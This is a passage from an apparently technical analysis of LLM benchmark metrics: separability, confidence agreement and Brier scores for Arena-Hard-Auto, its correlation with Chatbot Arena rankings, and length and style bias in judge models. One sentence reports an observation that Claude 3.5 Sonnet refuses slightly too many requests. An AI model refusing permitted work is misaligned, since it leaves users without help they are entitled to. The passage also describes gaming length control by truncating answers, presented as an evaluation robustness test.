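Leaving out the pairs that the arena can't separate is defensible, because its votes don't reliably order them. However, a benchmark then isn't penalized for false confidence. In the four-model example, the benchmark confidently ranks B above C, although the arena's votes don't justify any order. That pair scores 0 with either denominator.

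A single percentage also doesn't show how many pairs are reversed. With 165 pairs, 89.1% could mean either 147 in the right order, none reversed and 18 not separated, or 156 in the right order and nine reversed. A developer would much prefer a benchmark with the first result, because its only failure is that it leaves some pairs unseparated.

The denominator causes no trouble when the arena separates every pair. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, compared ten models whose arena intervals were all distinct, so both definitions use the same 45 pairs. It is then possible to work out the reversals from the published percentages:

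| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Same order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 80.0% | 75.5% | 35 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 73.3% | 64.4% | 31 | 2 |
| Raju and colleagues' own set | 84.4% | 84.4% | 38 | 0 |

Confidence agreement never exceeds separability here, as the definition requires. The reported figures probably contain an error, though. Raju and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.187 for Arena-Hard-Auto, but the benchmark reverses only one of the 45 model pairs and doesn't separate nine others, so at most ten pairs can be in the wrong order. With ten models, that means the correlation must be at least 0.39, so the reported correlation and the pair counts cannot describe the same two rankings.

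*EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests benchmarks generated by language models, states exactly which pairs of models its pairwise accuracy counts. It leaves out pairs that tie on the reference benchmark and counts a tie on the new benchmark as wrong. However, the measure uses scores without confidence intervals, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points.

### Scoring the benchmark as a forecaster

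LMSYS treats a benchmark as a forecast of how models will perform in the long run. It should be confident when two models clearly differ and uncertain when they are nearly equal. The third metric, the pair rank Brier score, measures this. The bootstrap gives each model a mean score m and a standard deviation s. Treating the scores as normally distributed and independent, the benchmark's forecast for models A and B is

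P(A ranks above B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead measured in standard deviations into a probability. The outcome is 1 if the arena rates A higher and 0 if it rates B higher. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)² over all pairs, and lower is better.

| Forecast for the model the benchmark favours | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
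|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If two benchmarks predict the same correct winner, one with probability 0.60 and the other with 0.90, Spearman's correlation does not distinguish between them. The Brier score does, and the penalty for the 0.60 forecast is 16 times as large (0.16 versus 0.01). If the predicted winner loses, the 0.60 forecast receives the smaller penalty.

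The Brier score can also use evidence that separability discards. Claude 3 Opus and Gemma-2-27B have overlapping intervals on the v0.1 leaderboard, so the pair adds 0 to the benchmark's confidence agreement. But their scores and intervals still give a forecast of about 0.95 that Claude ranks higher. The penalty is 0.002 if Claude ranks higher in the arena and 0.91 if Gemma does.

For the four models above, the Brier score is about 0.17, nearly all of it because the benchmark confidently ranked C and D in the wrong order. Forecasting 0.50 for every pair would score 0.25, so this one error in six pairs removes most of the advantage a perfect forecast would have over guessing.

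The metrics can rank benchmarks differently. MT-Bench separates 22.6% of pairs of models and AlpacaEval 83.2%, but MT-Bench has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.11. According to LMSYS, MT-Bench's forecasts are underconfident, while AlpacaEval makes more confident errors. Which benchmark is preferable depends on how serious a wrong choice would be for the developer.

Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.07. For comparison, LMSYS forecast the full ranking from 20,000 human votes drawn at random from the arena, and that forecast scored 0.08. The comparison gives a sense of the scale of these scores, but a difference of 0.01 from one random draw is too small to show that the judge forecasts better than that many voters.

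A benchmark can't realistically score zero, because LMSYS sets every outcome to 0 or 1 from the arena's ratings, even when those ratings don't clearly separate two models. There are 27 such pairs. Reasonable forecasts of 0.50 for these pairs alone would add 27 × 0.25/190, or 0.036, to a benchmark's score, which is about half of Arena-Hard-Auto's total.

### How strict the overlap test is

Requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Suppose two scores are independent and each has a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96s on either side, so the scores must be 3.92s apart before the intervals separate. The standard error of the difference is 1.41s, so an ordinary test at the 5% level requires a gap of only 2.77s. For two models with margins of ±2.5 points, the overlap test requires a gap of 5 points and the ordinary test 3.5.

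The test is probably even stricter than that for Arena-Hard-Auto, because all models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline answers. Their errors tend to go in the same direction, so the difference between two scores is more certain than their separate intervals indicate. The test is easier for pairs that include the baseline, GPT-4-0314. The baseline's interval has no width, so the other model's interval only has to exclude 50. GPT-4-0314 is one of the 20 models in the comparison, so this applies to 19 of the 190 pairs.

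A leaderboard of 20 models allows 190 pairwise comparisons, which is a good reason to use a strict test. If all the models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still separate about ten pairs by chance, while the overlap test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, would separate about one. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, applied both kinds of test to 378 pairs. The overlap test separated 155 pairs. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, separated 154 after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the overlap test's strictness roughly matched the correction in that case.

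The confidence level matters as well. With the 90% intervals of Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, the false-alarm rate of the overlap test rises to about 2%.

Although the test is strict for each pair, the overall percentage can make a benchmark look better than it is, because most pairs on a leaderboard are far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, counts only pairs of neighbours in the ranking. For the 20 models in LMSYS's comparison, the intervals on its April 2024 leaderboard separate 167 of the 190 pairs, but only seven of the 19 pairs of neighbours. This count treats the two labels for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as one model, and the total of 167 is one more than the published 87.4% implies. The intervals of six models with scores between 22.8 and 24.8 all overlap with one another.

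Separability depends on how much the tested models differ in strength. Adding a few very weak models would raise it without improving the benchmark. A separability of 87.4% therefore doesn't mean that a developer with two similar checkpoints has an 87.4% chance of telling them apart.

Other papers use the word for different calculations, so their figures are not comparable with Arena-Hard-Auto's. *EffiEval* (2025) keeps the overlap test but builds its intervals by drawing 50 subsets of a benchmark's questions. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) splits the data in half, finds the pairs of models that both halves rank in the same order, and checks how many keep that order in the combined ranking. With two of its three ranking methods, the result was 100% on all five benchmarks.

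### Confidence without validity

A developer can raise separability just by adding more prompts of the same kind, because this narrows the confidence intervals whatever the benchmark measures. With enough prompts, a benchmark that scored models only by the average length of their answers would separate almost every pair and give the same order on repeated runs, but it would only be ranking models by how much they write.

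Biased judges present the same problem in practice. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, separability hardly moved, but agreement with the arena fell sharply:

| Judge | Separability | Confidence agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 89.1% | 0.07 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 0.17 |

If the agreement figures are based on 165 pairs, Claude's judgments put at least 12 pairs, and possibly as many as 24, confidently in the wrong order. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments did so for at most nine. In one of its odder results, Claude scored Yi-34B, an open-weight model, at 46.6 and GPT-4-0613 at 30.6, while GPT-4-Turbo scored them at 23.1 and 37.9. Claude's 16-point gap is far outside the confidence intervals, so more prompts would only have made its ranking look more certain.

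The bootstrap can't detect this, because it resamples verdicts from the same judge. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* addresses this by combining judge verdicts with human votes. The method gives each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single one. In experiments with arena votes and three judges (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4), these sets were more likely than sets built from the judges' verdicts alone to contain the ranking that fits human preferences. But a developer needs some human votes to use the method, and an automatic benchmark is supposed to make those unnecessary.

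LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested several metrics on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to see how well each metric predicted how much people would like the language models trained with them. The new metrics, confidence agreement and separability, had some predictive power, but neither did better than plain accuracy. Choosing a reward model is a different task from ranking finished models, so the result doesn't settle how useful the metrics are for Arena-Hard-Auto.

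## Claimed and re-tested correlation with the live ranking

The best-known figure for Arena-Hard-Auto is the 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings that Li and colleagues report in their abstract. The figure is correct, but it covers only 20 models from April 2024 and one version of the arena's ranking. Later tests with other models gave lower correlations, including a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 in one test.

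### Where the 98.6% comes from

Li and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in the arena's ranking of 13 April 2024 that also appeared on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, and compared the benchmark's ranking of them with several of the arena's. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a Kendall correlation of K means that the benchmark orders 190 × (1 − K)/2 pairs differently from the arena.

| Arena ranking | Benchmark scores | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 | Confidence agreement |
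|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, all prompts | plain | 93.2% | 80.0% | 19 | 90.9% |
| English Hard Prompts | plain | 96.7% | 87.4% | 12 | 98.6% |
| English Hard Prompts, style-controlled | plain | 94.9% | 85.3% | 14 | 94.4% |
| English Hard Prompts, style-controlled | style-controlled | 98.6% | 93.7% | 6 | 98.6% |

The headline figure is the Spearman correlation in the last row. Comparing the benchmark with the arena's Hard Prompts ranking instead of its general English ranking removes seven of the 19 errors. Applying style control to both the arena votes and the benchmark's verdicts removes six more, but applying it to the votes alone makes the rankings match slightly less well.

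Comparing the benchmark with the Hard Prompts ranking is defensible, because the benchmark consists of hard English prompts and this is the closest ranking based on human votes. Applying style control to both rankings is also defensible, since it is meant to give a cleaner measure of substance. Neither choice appears in the abstract, however, so a reader could easily take 98.6% for the correlation with the arena's main leaderboard. The closest figure for that correlation is 93.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of about two places per model instead of one.

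The 98.6% figure also appears for a different metric, confidence agreement, in two of the four rows, and Li and colleagues' conclusion refers to 98.6% "agreement" with the arena. Most of the apparent rise from the launch post's 89.1% to 98.6% comes from the change of reference ranking, since the later figure for the general English ranking is only 90.9%.

The figure was also obtained with one judge, GPT-4-Turbo. For the same 20 models and the general English ranking, Spearman's correlation was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini gave 96.5%.

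In the tests of prompt selection, Wild-Hard-Auto reached 91.5%, compared with 45.5% for random WildChat prompts. On ten of the 20 models, the prompt sets selected by GPT-4-Turbo and by Llama-3-70B both reached 96.4%.

Changing the reference ranking can change which benchmark agrees with it more closely. Against the general English ranking, AlpacaEval put 21 pairs of models in the wrong order and MT-Bench 34. Against the style-controlled Hard Prompts ranking, AlpacaEval put 28 pairs in the wrong order and MT-Bench 21.

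### A re-test with 23 models

A year later, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with the arena's ranking of 18 April 2025. They ran Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 in its default configuration on 23 models. The strongest was Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tenth on the arena, and the weakest was Tulu 2 DPO 70B, in 119th place. These are the Spearman correlations:

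| Benchmark | With the style-controlled arena ranking | With the ranking without style control |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto, plain | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts with GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| AlignEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels | 0.885 | 0.848 |

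Liu and colleagues observe that all the alignment benchmarks they tested correlate less with the arena than their developers reported at release. They suspect that stronger models make the task harder. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation is lower only when compared with its headline figure. The plain benchmark's correlation with a general ranking without style control was 0.932 in 2024 and 0.936 in 2025, which shows no sign of a decline, although the two tests used different models and the earlier one used only English votes. AlpacaEval fell from 0.919 to 0.815 in the same comparison.

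The correlation of the style-controlled version did fall, from 0.986 to 0.882. One reason is that style control moved some models away from their arena ranks. Claude 3.5 Haiku is eighth of the 23 models on both the style-controlled arena ranking and the plain benchmark, but style control lifts it to second on the benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from first to a tie for fourth, although voters rank it first. In 2024, with a different set of models, style control had brought the benchmark closer to the voters' ranking. Liu and colleagues used a general arena ranking instead of the Hard Prompts one, which may account for part of the reversal.

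The test with GPT-4o suggests that the elaborate judging instructions are not essential for ranking models this far apart. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to name the better answer without giving reasons or calling a tie, and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders. This matched the arena ranking about as well as the default setup did and cost about $2 per model, a tenth as much.

The paper's own benchmark, AlignEval, tests how well models judge answers, without evaluating the answers they write. It relies on the finding that models that write better answers also tend to judge better. Liu and colleagues established this by having GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with those of GPT-4-0314 on Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts. Each of the 15 models then judged the same kind of comparison. The models' ranking by answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, was nearly the same as their ranking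 by agreement with GPT-4o's judgments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.971.

Liu and colleagues' result depends on a filter that discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, about half of them. Without the filter, the correlation was 0.793. On AlpacaEval's prompts it was 0.839 even with the filter, perhaps because those prompts are more open-ended and leave more room for taste.

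AlignEval consists of 2,671 of the filtered comparisons, for which GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the correct verdicts in advance. A new model judges the comparisons, and its score is its agreement with those verdicts. Since the verdicts already exist, the developer doesn't have to pay for a judge model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to judge well without improving its answers.

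IFEval's ranking matched the style-controlled arena ranking slightly better than Arena-Hard-Auto's did, even though IFEval doesn't measure whether anyone likes an answer. It has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, so it needs no judge. When models differ as much as these 23 do, a test can correlate strongly with human preferences without measuring them.

### How the range of models changes a correlation

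A benchmark's correlation with the live ranking depends on how far apart the models are as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose a judge underrates three models by 20 arena points and overrates three others by 20, and makes the same errors in two sets of six models. Neighbouring models are 50 points apart in one set and 10 points apart in the other.

| Model | Judge's error | Wide set: arena | Wide set: benchmark | Narrow set: arena | Narrow set: benchmark |
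|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 1500 | 1480 | 1500 | 1480 |
| B | +20 | 1450 | 1470 | 1490 | 1510 |
| C | −20 | 1400 | 1380 | 1480 | 1460 |
| D | +20 | 1350 | 1370 | 1470 | 1490 |
| E | −20 | 1300 | 1280 | 1460 | 1440 |
| F | +20 | 1250 | 1270 | 1450 | 1470 |

In the wide set, the benchmark orders every pair correctly, so Kendall's and Spearman's correlations are both 1. In the narrow set, the same errors put five of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers Kendall's correlation to 0.33 and Spearman's to 0.49. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

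The scores that Liu and colleagues publish show the same thing with real models. The plain version of Arena-Hard-Auto orders 29 of their 252 pairs differently from the style-controlled arena ranking, after leaving out one pair that shares an arena rank. This gives a Kendall correlation of about 0.77. Splitting the models into the ten that voters rank highest and the other 13 shows where the errors are:

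| Pairs | Number | In the wrong order | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model from each group | 130 | 2 | 2% |
| Both from the lower 13 | 78 | 12 | 15% |
| Both from the top ten | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| All pairs | 252 | 29 | 12% |

More than half of the pairs contain one model from each group, and the benchmark almost never misorders these. Among the top ten, Kendall's correlation is only about 0.32, and the other methods are no better. GPT-4o as the judge also misorders 15 pairs, and IFEval misorders 14. The style-controlled version of Arena-Hard-Auto orders 22 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, with two ties, which is barely better than chance.

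Ten models are too few for these shares to be precise, and some of the arena's own rankings are uncertain. But the ten models ranged from 10th to 51st on the arena, so they were not all ranked close together. A developer choosing between models of that class would have learned much less from the benchmark than they would expect from a correlation of 0.905.

### Version 2.0 against the arena

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested v2.0 against human votes in their experiment on varying the baseline. They compared their rankings of 22 models with the scores on the arena's text leaderboard of 11 September 2025. The table gives Kendall's correlation with that human ranking for each judge.

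| Judge | Average over all baselines | With o3-mini as baseline | With all pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.510 | 0.543 | 0.514 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.480 | 0.486 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.413 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.343 | 0.352 | 0.333 |

The published values are all multiples of 1/105, which fits the 210 pairs among 21 models but not the 231 among 22, so the comparison with humans seems to leave out one model. If so, DeepSeek-V3 with o3-mini as the baseline puts 54 of the 210 pairs in the wrong order, or about one in four, compared with half for guessing.

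These figures should be compared with the earlier Kendall correlations, which were 0.80 in Li and colleagues' test against the general English ranking and about 0.77 for Liu and colleagues' 23 models. They can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation of 0.9, because the two measures use different scales. Agreement still fell considerably, as the share of model pairs in the wrong order rose from 10% or 12% to about 26%. Several differences between the tests could have contributed.

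The choice of baseline model has little effect on the correlations in most cases, since comparing all pairs of models gives almost the same results as using o3-mini as the baseline. However, using o3 as the baseline lowered DeepSeek-V3's correlation to 0.324.

When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared all pairs on samples of 50 to 750 prompts, the average correlation with the human ranking hardly changed. More prompts would have raised it if random noise were the main problem, so a shortage of prompts isn't the cause either. The judges apparently prefer certain models to others more consistently than voters do, or in a different order.

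The choice of judge could greatly affect the correlation. In the 2024 test, replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B lowered Spearman's correlation from 93.2% to 70.5%. None of the five is an official judge of v2.0, and Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 might match the voters better than DeepSeek-V3 does. But GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 are capable models, and their correlations are still near 0.5.

The reference ranking also puts v2.0 at a disadvantage, because two thirds of v2.0's prompts are technical while the text leaderboard covers everything visitors ask. In 2024, switching to the Hard Prompts ranking removed seven of 19 errors. If the same share of DeepSeek-V3's 54 errors disappeared, 34 would remain and Kendall's correlation would be about 0.68. This is a rough guess, because a third of the v2.0 prompts ask for creative writing and would fit the Hard Prompts ranking less well.

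Style control probably accounts for less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked the models from win rates and Bradley-Terry fits without style terms, while the arena's main leaderboard probably included style control by then. In Liu and colleagues' test, this kind of mismatch lowered Spearman's correlation by 0.03.

The narrower range of models may well be the largest factor. The 20 models of 2024 included Vicuna-33B, which scored 8.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto, Claude 3 Opus, which scored 60.4, and GPT-4-Turbo, which was stronger still. The 22 models in the later test are mostly strong models released within about a year of one another, such as o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One would expect such a group to give a correlation roughly between Liu and colleagues' 0.32 for their top ten models and 0.77 for their full set.

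Nobody has changed these factors one at a time on the same models, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. The estimates are also imprecise, because with 21 models, Kendall's correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.16. The difference between GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 is so small that it doesn't mean much, but the drop from about 0.8 to 0.5 is harder to attribute to chance because it appears with every judge.

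### Changes in the arena's ranking

The human ranking depends on whether the arena applies style control. On a single day in April 2025, Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with the arena was 0.936 under one version of the ranking and 0.905 under the other. IFEval had a lower correlation than Arena-Hard-Auto with the version that gave 0.936 and a higher one with the version that gave 0.905. The arena later made style control the default on its main leaderboard, so "correlation with Chatbot Arena" now usually refers to a different ranking than it did in early 2024.

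Voters may also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1,260,967 arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and open-weight models, and tracked the verdicts on each pair over time, so any trend must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

The share of votes for "both are bad" on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared among returning voters, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first vote.

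The choice between two answers was much more stable. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% interval for the change over the seven and a half months of data runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The share fell at first in 2023, but that part of the data has few votes and covers a small set of early models.

Rising standards can still shrink the gaps between ratings. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each side in their own ratings. On that rule, suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, and 70% of all votes do so. Its total is then

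0.70 × 0.665 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.616

which corresponds to a lead of 82 points. If only 56% of votes pick a winner, roughly the drop that occurred during 2024, the total falls to 0.592 and the lead to 65 points. Voters still prefer the same model by the same margin when they choose, but its lead is a fifth smaller.

Smaller score gaps make models harder to separate with a given number of votes, so the arena can order fewer pairs with confidence. They also make it risky to compare a 50-point lead from 2023 with one from 2024. But the order of the models stays the same, so voters' rising standards do little to explain a lower rank correlation. The data end in August 2024, and voters may have behaved differently since.

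The models that voters compare have changed a lot. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average model in a battle had a rating of 823 in May 2023 and 1067 by August 2024. With a lead of that size, an average model from the later month should beat one from the earlier month about 80% of the time. A benchmark's correlation with the live ranking on one year's models is therefore weak evidence of how well it will correlate on the next year's.

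### What a developer can expect

Arena-Hard-Auto should nearly always rank models that are far apart, such as a small open-weight model and a leading commercial one, in the same order as the voters. It put only two of the 130 pairs between the two groups in Liu and colleagues' data in the wrong order. A developer who wants to know roughly which class a model belongs to can rely on it, though IFEval would probably do almost as well at no cost.

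The test of v2.0 is the best available guide for comparing models of the same generation from different developers. With an open-weight judge and o3-mini as the baseline, the expected Kendall correlation with the arena's main leaderboard is roughly 0.35 to 0.55, which means between a quarter and a third of model pairs are in the wrong order. The correlation should be somewhat higher for hard English prompts alone. These tests provide no equivalent figure for v2.0's official judges.

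Combining benchmarks improves the correlation, at least over a wide range of models. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's rank on Arena-Hard-Auto with its rank on IFEval, the Spearman correlation with the style-controlled arena ranking rose from 0.905 to 0.946. AlignEval combined with IFEval also reached 0.946, without using a judge. The benchmarks in each pair presumably have different errors, some of which cancel when the ranks are averaged.

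None of these experiments compares checkpoints from a single training run, although that is one of the main uses Li and colleagues had in mind. Two checkpoints usually write in a similar style, which should remove some of the disagreement between judge and voters. But they may also differ less in quality than any two models in the tests. A high correlation across models from different companies is therefore little evidence for or against the benchmark's ability to pick the better checkpoint.

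A developer who needs a current figure for the correlation can run the benchmark, with their usual judge, on about a dozen models that are close in strength to their new one and already have stable arena scores. They can then calculate Kendall's correlation within that group against whichever arena ranking matters for the product. The runs would cost about $240 at v0.1's price. A dozen models give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.2, but it would apply to the closely matched models the developer has to compare.

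## Bias towards long and formatted answers

LLM judges tend to prefer long answers with headers, bold text and lists. Arena voters do too, so a benchmark that predicts their votes should use a judge whose preference is equally strong. If the judge rewards style much more or much less than voters do, the benchmark will misrank models. Most experiments test only whether judges reward style at all, which is easier to establish.

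### How much voters reward style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high on the arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted two differences: GPT-4o-mini writes in lists and line breaks, and Claude refuses slightly too many requests.

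The regression has four style terms, like the version that Arena-Hard-Auto later adopted. It rescales the differences in style, and each coefficient measures how much a difference in that feature sways the voters. If the rescaling gives every feature a standard deviation of 1, which is the usual method, the coefficients translate directly into arena points:

| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent lead for a difference of one standard deviation | Coefficient if the regression omits length |
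|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 points | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 points | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 points | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 points | 0.056 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the votes. Formatting matters far less. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, presumably because long answers contain more lists and the list term had included some of the effect of length.

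Style visibly affects the human ranking that Arena-Hard-Auto is built to reproduce. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place in the arena's overall ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

### Length control on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval had a correction for length a few months earlier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

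P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + f × tanh(d/σ) + k × h)))

The first term, s, is the model's strength relative to the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and f is how much length affects the judge's preference. In the third, h is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and k is how much that difficulty affects the model's chances of winning.

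The second step sets d to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%.

The two corrections measure length differently. Arena-Hard-Auto uses the proportional difference, and AlpacaEval uses the absolute difference and flattens large values with the tanh function, which levels off at 1. The table compares them before Arena-Hard-Auto's final rescaling, with an invented standard deviation of 200 tokens for AlpacaEval's formula:

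| Answer lengths, in tokens | Arena-Hard-Auto: difference / sum | AlpacaEval: tanh(difference / 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 20/1,020 = 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 40 and 20 | 20/60 = 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500/1,500 = 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 1,500/2,500 = 0.60 | 1.00 |

Only the proportional measure distinguishes the first two cases.

AlpacaEval also fits f separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the scores already published. Arena-Hard-Auto instead estimates one set of style coefficients for all models.

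To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible while including everything necessary, or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Plain: concise | Plain: standard | Plain: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
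| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Without the correction, Claude 2.1 told to be detailed scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo told to be concise. The correction puts GPT-4 Turbo well ahead again. It removes nearly all the effect of the instructions on Mixtral's score, but Claude 2.1's score still varies by 12 points depending on the instructions. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a detailed answer can include useful material that a concise one lacks.

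Length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this improvement was suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

Correcting for length lets developers cheat in the other direction. If a developer cuts every weak answer down to a few characters, a naive regression attributes the losses to length and estimates a high score for the model at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of f reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

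Changing answer length without trying to game the benchmark can also shift the length-controlled score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied a model's target length and found length-controlled win rates between 23% and 29%.

### Telling models to write differently

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Arena-Hard-Auto with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They told three models to explain things in as much detail as possible, to be chatty, to use as much markdown (the notation for headers, bold text and lists) as possible, or to never use markdown.

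| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Flash: plain | Gemini 1.5 Flash: controlled | Llama-3.1-70B: plain | Llama-3.1-70B: controlled | GPT-3.5-Turbo: plain | GPT-3.5-Turbo: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 41.7 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| Detailed | 80.0 | 71.2 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Chatty | 68.2 | 61.5 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 17.1 | 27.3 |
| Much markdown | 74.5 | 69.3 | 44.9 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
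| No markdown | 61.7 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 18.0 | 30.4 |

Without style control, each model scored highest when told to answer in detail. Llama gained nine points, from 44.5 to 53.5, as its average answer grew from 606 to 834 tokens. The other two models gained less than three points each. With style control, every model scored highest with no special instruction. Llama scored 41.7 that way and 39.8 when told to answer in detail.

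Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the style-controlled score by changing length or markdown. The results support this for extra length and markdown, but none of the instructions asked for brevity, and the attack on AlpacaEval exploited short answers.

The conclusion also doesn't account for the penalty for markdown. Extra markdown hardly changed Llama's score without style control (44.9 against 44.5), so the judge apparently gave it no net reward. Style control still lowered the markdown version to 34.9, nearly seven points below the ordinary version. The other two models' markdown versions also scored five to six points below their ordinary versions. Scores in this range usually have margins of error of two to three points, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the gaps.

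If the markdown left the substance of the answers unchanged, the correction penalised Llama for a benefit it never received. The regression assumes that each further increase in the style measure helps by the same amount, but a few headers may improve a judge's rating while more add nothing. The instruction may instead have made the answers worse while their attractive formatting hid the damage from the judge, in which case the lower score is fair. Testing the same text with and without formatting would distinguish the two explanations.

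The way the benchmark pairs models makes such errors more likely. Every model faces the same baseline, and the regression estimates a separate strength for each model. If a model always writes long answers, its overall win rate doesn't separate the effects of strength and length. The regression has to estimate the style coefficients from whether a model does better on prompts where its answers are unusually long compared with the baseline's. Applying those coefficients to a model that uses heavy markdown on every prompt is an extrapolation.

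The size of Llama's gain is less certain because the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5 in this experiment but 55.7 on the leaderboard in the same paper. This difference is larger than the gain from the instruction to be detailed. GPT-3.5-Turbo's two scores agree to within 0.2 points, so the Llama runs probably differed in some setting.

### Whether judges reward length more than voters do

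Li and colleagues don't report the judge's style coefficients, but their results allow a rough estimate of the one for length. The regression adds up its terms in log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. On that scale, Llama's detailed version led the ordinary one by 0.36 before style control and trailed it by 0.08 afterwards, so the style terms account for a difference of 0.44.

The baseline's answers average 423 tokens. The proportional length difference from the baseline is 0.18 for Llama's ordinary answers and 0.33 for its detailed ones, a gap of 0.15. If length explains nearly all of the 0.44, the judge's length coefficient is about 0.44/0.15, or 3. The same calculation gives about 2 for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

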